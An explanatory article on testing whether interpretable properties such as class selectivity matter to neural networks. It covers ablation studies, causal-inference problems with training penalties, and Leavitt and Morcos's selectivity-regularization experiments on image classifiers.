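# Training a model to have more or less of an interpretable property, as a test of whether the property matters

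## Interpretable properties and the limits of ablation

A training intervention is a deliberate change to how a neural network learns, made to alter some property of its internals and see how its performance changes. The properties are ones people can interpret, such as a neuron responding mainly to pictures of dogs, or only a handful of neurons being active at once. Much of interpretability research, the effort to explain how networks produce their outputs, starts from such properties. To find out whether networks need them, researchers first compared networks with one another and switched off parts of trained ones. Both methods had problems, so some researchers began changing the training itself.

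### Networks, losses and penalties

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of many units. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. In convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, "unit" here means a whole feature map, which is a grid of activations that records how strongly one pattern appears at each position in the image. Together, a layer's activations are the network's representation of the input at that layer. An image classifier turns its last representation into a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score.

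Training sets the weights. The network processes examples with known answers, a formula called the training loss converts its errors into a number, and an algorithm nudges every weight in the direction that lowers this number, many thousands of times over. An ordinary loss depends only on the network's answers, not on how the network arrives at them. Researchers can add a term that does depend on the internals:

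total loss = task loss + λ × measure

The measure is a number computed from activations or weights, and λ sets how much it counts towards the total loss. A positive λ steers training towards weights that keep the measure low, and a negative λ steers it towards weights that keep the measure high. If λ is 0.1 and a change of weights lowers the measure from 0.6 to 0.2, the added term falls by 0.04, so the total loss falls as long as the task loss rises by less than 0.04. Researchers call such a term a penalty, or regularizer. The most familiar one, weight decay, penalizes large weights and has nothing to do with interpretability.

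### A property and its measure

Most of the experiments concern selectivity, sparsity or disentanglement. A unit has class selectivity when it responds much more to one class of input than to the others. A network has activation sparsity when any one input activates few of its units, and weight sparsity when few of its connections are non-zero. A representation is disentangled when each of its coordinates tracks one factor of variation in the data, such as an object's colour or size. Shower controls are disentangled in this sense if one knob sets the temperature and another the flow, but not if there are hot and cold taps, since turning either changes both.

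None of these descriptions is yet a number, and a penalty needs a number. For class selectivity a common choice is the index that Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted from neuroscience. Take a unit's average activation for its preferred class, μ_max, and its average across all the other classes, μ_rest. Then

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

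The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to everything and 1 for a unit that is active for one class only. It is easy to compute, but a unit can score high without being what people mean by a dog detector. For example, a unit might activate at strength 1 for 5 of 100 dog photographs and 10 of 10,000 other photographs, and stay at 0 for the rest. Its average activations are 0.05 and 0.001, so its index is 0.96. Yet it misses 95 of the 100 dogs, and two thirds of the photographs that activate it contain no dog.

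Real networks show similar mismatches. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared several measures of selectivity on the same units of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and found that their estimates diverged. Both the index and precision, which is the share of a unit's most activating images that come from a single class, made units look more selective than they were. Even the most selective units had poor hit rates, high false-alarm rates or both. Two studies that disagree about "selectivity" may therefore have measured different things, and a penalty that changes the index does not necessarily change the property.

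### Comparing networks

The simplest way to judge whether a property matters is to compare many networks and see whether those with more of it perform better. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of identical design on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured how fast each lost accuracy as they switched off more of its units. The networks that generalised best to new images also lost accuracy most slowly. In another 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to unit removal and test accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.914, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales activations during training, made networks more robust to unit removal and their units less selective.

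This evidence doesn't establish that selectivity is bad for a network, because batch normalisation changes much else about training, and the 200 networks differed in learning rate (the size of each weight update), which could affect generalisation and robustness separately. Morcos and colleagues raised a similar problem with a 2017 result by Bau and colleagues, who found that networks with more concept-selective units did better on an action-recognition dataset. Larger networks have more units of every kind, and selectivity rises with depth, so size and depth might fully explain that result.

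### Switching units off

Ablation avoids comparisons between networks. The researcher takes one trained network, holds a unit's activation at zero for every input, and measures how much worse the network performs. If selectivity matters, removing the most selective units should do the most damage. In networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Morcos and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.095 between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, an effect that came mostly from the early layers. They suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that explanations of networks based on such units might mislead.

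However, removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing the average over all classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed units from a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. The overall change was small because a 23-point loss on one class in 365 lowers the average by only about 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

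The worst of 365 class-level drops will look large partly by chance, so the study's control is important. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's coordinates at random and removed the rotated directions instead of the actual units. Removing the actual units did more concentrated damage. Removing more selective units also did more harm to the worst-hit class, even though selectivity remained a poor guide to overall damage. The bed unit therefore matters a great deal for bedrooms and hardly at all for the overall score, which is consistent with the earlier finding.

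Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, suspected a different flaw, which is that large networks have units to spare, so removing one may reveal little about its importance. They ranked units by how informative or selective each was about the class, then removed them cumulatively from either end of the ranking. Across a whole network, informative units again looked unimportant or worse. Within a single layer, more informative units were more important, at least in networks with the ReLU activation, which sets negative inputs to zero. This is Simpson's paradox, in which pooling groups reverses a trend that holds within each. First-layer units individually carried little class information, but the second layer was built on them. Second-layer units carried more, but largely duplicated one another.

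That explanation only partly reconciles the results. Morcos and colleagues had also looked layer by layer, and found a negative relation in early layers and none in later ones. Their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues saw a much weaker relation when they used it too. Whether selective units look important may therefore depend partly on the training setup.

The best-known dispute over a single unit concerns a language model. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a model with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in about 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on that unit classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed the unit at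 a positive or negative value, the reviews the model wrote mostly had the matching tone.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, then deleted this "sentiment neuron" from the classifier's inputs. Accuracy fell from 92.28% to 91.77% on IMDB and rose slightly on a second set of film reviews. On that second set, classifiers that used 100 randomly chosen units usually beat one that used the sentiment neuron alone. These results show that plenty of information about sentiment exists elsewhere in the model. But Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier after the deletion and left the language model unchanged, so they did not test whether the model uses the neuron when it writes. The steering experiment is still the better evidence on that question.

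### Two redundant units

Suppose a small classifier must pick out dogs from among dogs, cats, wolves and deer. It has four units. A and B both respond to dogs alone, C responds to pets and D to canines:

| Image | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wolf | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Deer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trained network answers "dog" whenever A + B exceeds 0.5, and it gives C and D no weight. Removing A alone changes no answers, because a dog still scores 1 through B, and removing B alone changes none because a dog still scores 1 through A. Both units therefore appear worthless when tested one at a time, even though the network misses every dog when both are removed.

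*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) compares this situation to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle still breaks if you take away either rock, but it would be odd to say that neither rock broke it. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) found pairs of units in a small digit classifier whose joint removal did more damage than the two separate removals added together. Morcos and colleagues pointed out that dropout, which silences random units during training, can encourage a network to store the same information in several places.

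It is unclear how often redundancy is this complete. Mueller notes that effects in networks often add up, in which case ablating any one component has a measurable effect, and that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated the two-rocks case in a large language model. Researchers had found a similar case in these models, in which backup components take over only once another component is gone. Testing every combination of units would catch all such cases, but there are far too many combinations to test.

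Even a complete search would leave a second problem. Removing A and B together can show that this trained network needs dog-selective units to recognise dogs, but not that every network does. Another network could learn to answer "dog" when C + D exceeds 1.5, since a dog is the only canine pet in the set. It would make no mistakes, and its units would score 0.5 on the selectivity index, where A and B score 1. Ablation cannot reveal this alternative because it leaves the remaining weights unchanged, and those weights were learned with A and B present.

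Retraining a network after ablation is a slightly better test of whether a property matters. Meyes and colleagues repeatedly removed filters from one of the two most important layers of VGG-19, a large image classifier, and retrained it after each round. With about 80% of the layer's filters removed, accuracy recovered to within 4 points of the original. Those particular filters were evidently replaceable, but the remaining filters may have had the same properties as the removed ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network could perform well without those properties.

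### The call for falsifiable hypotheses

*Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) raises both problems and adds that ablation cannot show whether having selectivity benefits a network. A companion essay, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), traces the confusion to researchers' habit of finding a striking unit, or making a striking picture of what excites it, and assuming that the unit matters to the network. Leavitt and Morcos call instead for hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong, and they build one up in stages.

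Their example of a very weak hypothesis is that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function, since no result would count against it. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable but doesn't cover what they do. A better hypothesis predicts that removing them will lower accuracy. Their strong version predicts that removing a curve-selective neuron should hurt accuracy on round objects, in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. It also includes an alternative explanation, that the network relies on combinations of units, in which case removing a curve-selective combination should do more damage than removing any single unit.

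Leavitt and Morcos say that this version separates necessity from sufficiency, but that claim seems too strong. It is still an ablation experiment, and elsewhere in the same essay they say that ablating single neurons cannot show that selectivity is sufficient or that a network has to learn it. Testing those claims requires intervening before the weights are settled. They therefore added a class selectivity penalty to the training loss, which let them raise or lower selectivity while the network was still learning and could adapt.

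## The causal argument, premise by premise

Leavitt and Morcos described their penalty as "a single knob" for controlling class selectivity. That description fits only if the penalty changes selectivity and nothing else that affects performance. If it changes other things too, a gain or loss in accuracy may have little to do with selectivity. The same problem arises with every property researchers try to raise or lower during training.

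### Two paths from the penalty to the outcome

As in the previous section, the researcher adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

loss = task loss + λR

R is usually the measure of the property itself, and λ is the strength of the penalty. (Leavitt and Morcos subtract α times the average selectivity, so in their experiments a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it.) The researcher trains networks at several strengths, repeats each strength with several seeds, which are the random starting points of training, and compares the results. The explanation she hopes for is a chain:

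strength → property → outcome

But the strength can also affect the outcome along a second path:

strength → everything else the penalty changes → outcome

A penalty on selectivity alters the weight updates throughout training, so it may also change the size of the weights, the speed of learning or the number of units that never activate. Any of these could raise or lower accuracy by itself. The experiment measures only the combined effect of these changes and the change in selectivity.

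### Hard and soft interventions

Medicine has the same problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an experimenter gives patients an ineffective drug, and they recover better because of the placebo effect. Taking the drug is therefore correlated with recovery, even though the drug itself doesn't contribute to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out four conditions, from the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, that rule out such cases. If an intervention is to show whether X causes Y, then:

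- the intervention alone determines the value of X;
- it doesn't affect Y by a route that bypasses X;
- it doesn't itself result from something that affects Y by such a route;
- it leaves Y's other causes unchanged, apart from those on the route through X.

In a penalty experiment, X is the property and Y is usually accuracy. The researcher can fairly easily ensure that nothing influences both the choice of penalty strength and the accuracy, by using the same data, settings and seeds at every strength. It is much harder to leave the other causes of accuracy unchanged. And no penalty determines the property by itself, because how selective a network becomes also depends on its data, design and seed.

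Eberhardt and Scheines (2006), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, call an intervention "hard" if it overrides the usual causes of its target and "soft" if it shifts the target while those causes continue to operate. Assigning a drug by coin flip is a hard intervention, because a patient's age no longer affects whether they get it. Giving people an extra $10,000 a year is soft, because their income still depends on their education and their parents' income. Penalizing a property during training is also soft, because the property's usual causes still affect it.

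Eberhardt and Scheines point out that a hard intervention on X removes any correlation that comes from a common cause of X and Y, while a soft one leaves it in place. If the less selective networks at a given penalty strength are also more accurate, some feature of their seeds may have produced both results. The researcher therefore has to compare the average network at different penalty strengths.

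Ablation, by contrast, is a hard intervention. *The Hydra Effect (2023)*, a study of how language models compensate for the loss of a component, describes it as setting an activation to a new value and letting the effects spread through the rest of the network. But ablation acts on an activation in a trained network. Researchers have no comparable way to set a whole network's selectivity to 0.2 during training, because selectivity summarises the combined effect of thousands of weights.

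### The penalty as an instrument

Economists and medical researchers often use a method called instrumental variables to draw causal conclusions from soft interventions. An instrument is something that shifts X and thereby reveals X's effect on Y. *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies* (Walker, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) gives three assumptions that define an instrument: it must be associated with X (relevance), share no uncontrolled common cause with Y (independence), and affect Y only through X (the exclusion restriction).

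One of their examples closely resembles a penalty experiment. Researchers wanted to know how reducing amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, affects cognition. They could not set amyloid levels directly, so they used a trial's random allocation to an amyloid-lowering drug as the instrument. In a penalty experiment, the penalty strength corresponds to the allocation, the property to amyloid, and accuracy to cognition.

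The simplest estimate divides the change in Y by the change in X. If a penalty lowers average selectivity from 0.6 to 0.2 while accuracy rises from 70% to 72%, the estimate is 2 / (−0.4), or −5, meaning that each 0.1 increase in selectivity lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. This also assumes that every 0.1 matters equally, which could easily be false. A network might lose selectivity harmlessly down to some level and then start to fail.

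The exclusion restriction is the argument's weakest premise. The researcher can check relevance by measuring selectivity and ensure independence by choosing the penalty strengths herself. *Mixed-effects two-stage residual inclusion methods for individual patient data meta-analysis* explains that the data cannot verify the exclusion restriction, so researchers have to defend it from what they know about how the instrument works. Even random allocation can violate it, and Walker and colleagues mention trials in which people know that they are in the control group and seek treatment elsewhere. Networks can't react this way, but a penalty can affect accuracy in many ways other than through selectivity.

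### Ambiguous and fat-handed changes

A further difficulty arises when X summarizes several underlying quantities. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who conclude that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. The researchers don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Total cholesterol is "medium" when one kind is high and the other is low, but in the paper's invented figures, the probability of heart disease is then 0.1 if HDL is high and 0.8 if LDL is high.

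Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has no single effect. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. A randomised trial would not reveal the ambiguity, because it would measure only the effect of whichever drug or diet it used. The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. In a second set of figures, both ways of reaching a medium level give a probability of 0.3, so it doesn't matter which one a treatment uses.

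Average selectivity has the same structure. Take a unit whose average activation is 1.0 for dogs and 0.2 for every other class. Here are three ways to halve its selectivity index:

| Change to the unit | Dogs | Other classes | Index | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| Weaker response to dogs | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Stronger response to other classes | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
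| Constant of 0.6 added to every activation | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.8 |

Weakening the response to dogs removes most of the difference between that response and the response to everything else. Adding a constant to every response leaves the difference unchanged, and the next layer can subtract the constant. Two penalties that both lower the index to 0.33 could therefore have quite different effects on accuracy.

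Ambiguity concerns the different ways of changing the target. An intervention is "fat-handed" when it also changes things other than the target, much as a thick finger presses neighbouring keys. *Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions (2024)* includes a simple model in which an action always changes its target and changes each of the target's neighbours with probability p. With four neighbours, the action changes the target alone one time in 16 if p = 0.5, and one time in 10,000 if p = 0.9.

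Penalties are probably both soft (they influence the property without fixing its value) and fat-handed (they change other things too). In *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, Eronen (2018) argued that psychological interventions have the same two problems, and that there were no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from them. Researchers who train networks are in a better position than psychologists, because they can record every weight and activation and can repeat a run from the same seed without the penalty. They can use those records to find out what else changed, but not which of the changes affected accuracy.

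The same problem arises when researchers work only with trained models. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that many interventions on these models' features alter several behaviours at once, which makes it unclear what any one feature does.

### Five premises and their objections

The full argument from a penalty experiment to a conclusion about ordinary networks has five premises:

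1. The penalty moves the measure.
2. The measure tracks the property.
3. The property has not moved elsewhere in the network.
4. The outcome changes only through the property.
5. The altered network tells us about ordinary ones.

Researchers can check directly whether the penalty changes the measure. It might not, because they compute the penalty on small batches during training, and a batch may contain few images of any one class. A penalty could lower selectivity within batches but have less effect over the whole dataset. Leavitt and Morcos computed the index on batches during training but on the entire test set for their reported results, so those results would show whether this had happened.

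It is more doubtful that the measure tracks the property. Gale and colleagues had already found that different measures of selectivity disagree about the same units. Training also favours whichever change lowers the measure with the least harm to task performance, and adding a constant to a unit's activations may lower it with no harm at all. So a measure that works well on ordinary networks could become misleading once training acts on it directly. Checking a second measure that is not in the loss gives some protection, and Leavitt and Morcos confirmed that their penalty also lowered one.

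The property may also move somewhere the measure doesn't cover. *Phenomenological Causality (2022)* gives the example of a strict speed limit, which may reduce traffic on one road by sending drivers onto others. In a network, selectivity could move from single units to combinations of units. Suppose one unit has an average activation of 3 for dogs and 2 for cats, and another has 2 for dogs and 3 for cats. With only these two classes, each unit has a selectivity index of just 0.2. But the first unit's activation minus the second's averages 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, so the pair can still clearly signal which animal is present. Leavitt and Morcos looked for this displacement and concluded it did not explain their results.

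How serious displacement is depends on the claim being tested. A network that performs well with selectivity only in combinations of units is a counterexample to the claim that networks need selectivity in single units, but not to the claim that they need a representation of dogs.

The exclusion restriction is the premise that the outcome changes only through the property. A fat-handed penalty violates it whenever one of its side effects influences accuracy. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency (2026)*, which deals with tests of reasoning, recommends keeping interventions as local as possible and specifying what changes and what stays the same. A penalty that acts on every layer throughout training is not local, so researchers need controls, such as a placebo penalty of similar strength that leaves the property alone. The result may also be ambiguous, because even if the whole effect passes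 through selectivity, it may be specific to one way of lowering selectivity.

Finally, results from an altered network may not apply to ordinary ones. A penalty can lead training to a solution it would never otherwise reach, in which nearly every weight may be different. Even if selectivity is harmless or useless in that solution, it could still be important in the solutions that ordinary training finds. Comparing several penalty strengths helps a little, because the effects of a very weak penalty are more relevant to ordinary networks than those of a penalty that removes almost all selectivity.

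### One gain in accuracy, three explanations

An invented example shows how much depends on the exclusion restriction. A researcher trains networks at three strengths and records their selectivity, the average size of their weights (in arbitrary units) and their accuracy:

| Strength | Selectivity | Weight size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 10 | 70% |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 8 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 6 | 72% |

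At least three causal structures fit these results exactly, so the results alone don't show that selectivity harms accuracy. The last two columns of the table below give the accuracy expected under each structure if the researcher could change one quantity and hold the other at its original value.

| Effect of selectivity | Accuracy (%) | Only selectivity falls, to 0.2 | Only weight size falls, to 6 |
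|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 73 − 5 × selectivity | 72% | 70% |
| None | 75 − 0.5 × weight size | 70% | 72% |
| Helpful | 77 + 5 × selectivity − weight size | 68% | 74% |

If selectivity is harmful, the whole 2-point gain in accuracy comes from reducing it, and if selectivity has no effect, the whole gain comes from the smaller weights. If selectivity is helpful, reducing it lowers accuracy by 2 points, but the smaller weights add 4, so the net gain is still 2. The instrumental-variable estimate is −5 in all three cases, but the true effect of selectivity is −5, 0 and +5 respectively. Without the exclusion restriction, we can't tell from the experiment even whether selectivity helps or harms the network.

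Testing more strengths would not help, because selectivity and weight size fall together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the same point with two systems of equations that imply the same observed correlations but different effects of an intervention. In real experiments the two quantities would also vary between seeds, so the researcher could look for networks with low selectivity and large weights. But she would then be comparing networks at the same strength, and some unmeasured feature of the seeds might explain the difference. A better approach would be to find another intervention that changes weight size but not selectivity.

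### Dispensable, sufficient, helpful and harmful

Whichever of the three structures is correct, a network with a selectivity of only 0.2 reached 72% accuracy, so it didn't need a selectivity of 0.6 to do that well. This is true even if the smaller weights account for the entire gain.

A property is dispensable for a task if some network performs the task well without it, so one such network is enough to prove the claim. The proof does not need the exclusion restriction, because it holds whatever else training changed. Nor does the network have to resemble ordinary networks. The premises about the measure and about displacement still matter, because the network has to lack the property and not just score low on an index.

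A property is dispensable only relative to a level of performance. In the example where selectivity is helpful, a network with small weights and a selectivity of 0.6 would reach 74%. That much selectivity would then be dispensable for 72% accuracy, but nobody would have shown that it is dispensable for 74%. Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether a network without the property performs "well" when it does slightly worse than usual.

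A single network that performs well without the property shows that the property isn't indispensable. Failures are weaker evidence, however many there are. If every network trained with a strong penalty on the property performs badly, the property might be indispensable. But the penalty might also have disrupted training in some other way, or there might be good networks without the property that this training method doesn't find.

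Sufficiency is more confusing, because researchers use the word in several senses. Strictly, a property is sufficient if every network that has it performs well. One network that has the property and performs badly disproves this, again without assuming the exclusion restriction. Strict sufficiency is also implausible, since a network could have perfect dog detectors and an output layer that labels every dog a cat. Leavitt and Morcos use the word differently, equating the question of sufficiency with whether the presence of selectivity is beneficial. The claim that selectivity is beneficial needs much more evidence.

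A property is helpful if performance would improve when the network had more of it and everything else stayed the same, and harmful if performance would get worse. Both claims are about networks that differ only in the property, so supporting them requires the exclusion restriction or some substitute for it. If accuracy rises when training reduces selectivity, that can therefore prove that high selectivity is dispensable without proving that it is harmful. For a claim about the selectivity that networks normally learn, the altered networks must also be a reasonable guide to ordinary ones.

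### Dispensable does not mean unused

A network can use a property it could have done without. A commuter who drives to work uses her car, even if a train would get her there just as quickly.

The four-unit dog classifier from the previous section shows this. The original network outputs "dog" when A or B is active, and the alternative network outputs "dog" when the pet unit C and the canine unit D are both active. Both networks are always correct. The alternative shows that the task doesn't require dog-specific units like A and B, but the original still uses them and can't recognise a dog without them. If ordinary training always produced the original network, an explanation of ordinary networks that left out A and B would be wrong.

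Evidence about use has to come from the ordinary network itself. There, "necessary" and "sufficient" have yet another meaning, since they describe a component's effect on one trained network's outputs. If a researcher sets A to 1 while the network processes a photograph of a cat, the network outputs "dog", so A is sufficient for that output. But A is not necessary, because B alone is enough for the network to output "dog" when shown a dog. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations (2026)* proves that this can happen in a more general model, by constructing cases in which copying any single component's activation from another run is sufficient to change the output, although no single component is necessary. Testing only for necessity or only for sufficiency would therefore give an incomplete account of what the network uses.

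Both tests together may still leave the explanation incomplete. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi et al., 2024) warns that researchers often find a component with a causal effect and treat this as an explanation, without working out what the component does. A training intervention explains even less about ordinary networks. It can show that a network without selective units is possible, but researchers have to examine the ordinary network to learn whether it uses the selective units it has.

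## Need, sufficiency and harm: class selectivity in image classifiers

Leavitt and Morcos trained more than a thousand image classifiers with their class selectivity penalty, varying it from strongly discouraging selectivity to strongly encouraging it. They concluded that selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance and can even harm it. Their results are good evidence that networks don't need much of their selectivity to perform well, but weaker evidence that selectivity harms performance.

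### From one unit to the loss

To score a unit, Leavitt and Morcos average its feature map over all positions in an image, which gives one number per image. They use these numbers to calculate the class selectivity index defined in the opening section, (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest). A unit that averages 2.0 for its preferred class and 0.5 for the rest scores 1.5 / 2.5, or 0.6. The index depends only on the ratio of the two averages, so any unit that responds four times as strongly to its preferred class also scores 0.6, and any unit that responds twice as strongly scores 0.33.

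The index is differentiable, which means that the training algorithm can work out how a tiny change in each weight would change it. It can therefore go straight into the loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α × μ_SI

Cross-entropy is the usual task loss for classifiers, and it is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. μ_SI is the network's average selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos average the index over the units in each layer and then average the layers, so that later layers, which have more units, don't dominate the average. If one layer has 64 units with an average index of 0.2 and another has 512 units with an average of 0.5, averaging the two layers gives 0.35, while pooling all 576 units gives 0.47.

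A negative α discourages selectivity, a positive one encourages it, and an α of 0 gives an ordinary network.

### The design

Leavitt and Morcos ran their main experiments on ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, using Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They also trained ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They trained each of these three networks from 20 random seeds at every value of α. They later added the larger ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet, with five seeds per value. For each run, they kept the weights with the best validation accuracy, then measured accuracy and selectivity on separate test images.

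The penalty and the measurements both excluded the output layer. Each output unit stands for one class, so a network with an unselective output layer could not classify images.

The penalty changed selectivity over the whole test set, so it was not acting mostly on noise in the training batches, which held only about 20 images per class for ResNet18 and 26 for ResNet20. Average test-set selectivity fell steadily as α became more negative. It also rose with positive α, though less consistently at large values in the two CIFAR-10 networks.

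### Lowering selectivity

Reducing selectivity made ResNet18 more accurate. At α = −1, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and test accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%, with 95% confidence intervals of less than ±0.2 points on both accuracies. This drop in selectivity means that a typical unit went from responding about 2.1 times as strongly to its preferred class as to other classes to about 1.6 times. Accuracy was significantly above normal at every tested α from −0.1 to −2.5, so the gain doesn't depend on one choice of α. ResNet50's accuracy rose by more than a point.

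The improvement did not continue indefinitely. At α = −3 selectivity was down to 0.12 and accuracy was back to its ordinary level, and below a selectivity of about 0.10 it got steadily worse. On CIFAR-10 there was no improvement at all, but the networks lost most of their selectivity at little cost:

| Network | Dataset | Ordinary selectivity | Reduced to | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
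| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2 points |
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | None detected |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None detected |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 points |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 point |

Leavitt and Morcos write that ResNet20 learns more than three times the selectivity it needs for maximum accuracy. That slightly overstates the result, because the loss of accuracy was already statistically significant when selectivity had fallen threefold, to 0.07. The 2.5-fold reduction in their abstract is the safer figure. VGG16's accuracy fell slightly but significantly even at the weakest penalty on selectivity they tried.

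The effect also depended on the layer. Penalizing selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy and made little difference to ResNet20's. Penalizing it in only the last three layers lowered ResNet20's accuracy and raised ResNet18's by less than half a point, and only over a narrow range of penalty strengths. The authors infer that selectivity is less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers than in late ones.

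### Raising selectivity

Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in all four networks. For ResNet18, the drop was significant at α = 0.1, the smallest positive value tested, and accuracy fell to about 25% by α = 5. At a strength of 2, networks trained towards selectivity were 6 percentage points less accurate than networks trained away from it. ResNet20's accuracy fell even faster. Leavitt and Morcos describe ordinary networks as being at the edge of a "performance cliff".

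Some of that collapse follows from the arithmetic of the loss. At α = 5, raising average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.95 would lower the loss by 3.0. Guessing at random among 200 classes gives a cross-entropy of only 5.3, so training can reduce the total loss by increasing selectivity even if accuracy drops a great deal. The result at α = 0.1 is more informative, because the penalty can lower the loss by at most 0.065, even if every unit reaches an index of 1. Accuracy still fell, whereas a penalty of the same size in the opposite direction raised it.

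Leavitt and Morcos considered other explanations for the lost accuracy, including that the penalty produced dead units. If a ReLU unit's input is negative for every training image, its weights stop receiving updates and its output stays at zero. In ResNet20 the proportion of dead units grew roughly in line with α, so the network might have lost accuracy because it had fewer working units. Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment with leaky ReLUs, which pass on a fraction of a negative input and so keep learning. The dead units disappeared, but accuracy still collapsed, although the leakiest version helped a little at large α. In ResNet18 no more than 3% of units ever died, so dead units could not have caused its decline.

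Units might also have become selective by ceasing to respond to most images. A unit that responds only faintly, and only to a few images from one class, has an index close to 1 but is of little use to the network. In ResNet18, units that didn't respond to at least half the images made up more than a tenth of the total only at α = 10 and above, well above the α at which accuracy had fallen by more than 4 points. Such units became more common in ResNet20, but at α = 0.7, where accuracy was already down by 5 points, most units still responded to over 80% of images.

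Nearly every unit changed its preferred class at least once during training, so the penalty doesn't seem to have locked units into the classes they happened to prefer at the start. In ResNet18, these changes became rarer at α = 0.3 and above, but they were about as frequent as in ordinary networks at 0.1 and 0.2, where accuracy had already dropped. Accuracy fell slightly less when the penalty was introduced gradually, which suggests that part of the damage comes from the penalty's effects early in training.

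### Selectivity in combinations of units

Leavitt and Morcos ran two checks for displacement, in which selectivity moves from single units into combinations of units, as in the dogs and cats example in the previous section.

The simpler one to interpret is a search for the most selective combinations of units. For each layer, they searched for the rotation of the coordinates with the highest average selectivity. Without the restriction to rotations, the search would have pointed every new coordinate in the single most selective direction. They fitted the rotation on validation images and measured the selectivity of the new coordinates on test images. This selectivity also fell as the penalty grew stronger, in both ResNet18 and ResNet20. If the penalty had only moved selectivity from single units into combinations, a good rotation would have recovered it.

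The last two convolutional layers were an exception. The best rotation there recovered nearly the same selectivity regardless of the penalty's strength, so any selectivity that single units lost was still available in combinations of units. The authors suggest that closeness to the output limits the penalty's effect. That makes sense, because the output layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the activations below it, which works well only if some weighted sums are selective. The authors' statement that the penalty reduces selectivity "across all basis sets" (for every choice of coordinates) is therefore too strong for these layers.

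They call the recovered selectivity an upper bound, but their numerical search may have missed the best rotation. A more serious problem is that the score depends on how far they shifted each coordinate. The index requires activations of zero or more, and rotated coordinates can be negative, so they shifted each one until its lowest value was zero. Suppose a coordinate averages 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. If its lowest value on any image is −3, the shifted averages are 4 and 2 and the index is 0.33. If one unusual image has a value of −9, the shifted averages are 10 and 8 and the index is 0.11, even though the coordinate separates dogs from cats just as well. A low score after rotation therefore doesn't prove that the combinations carry little class information.

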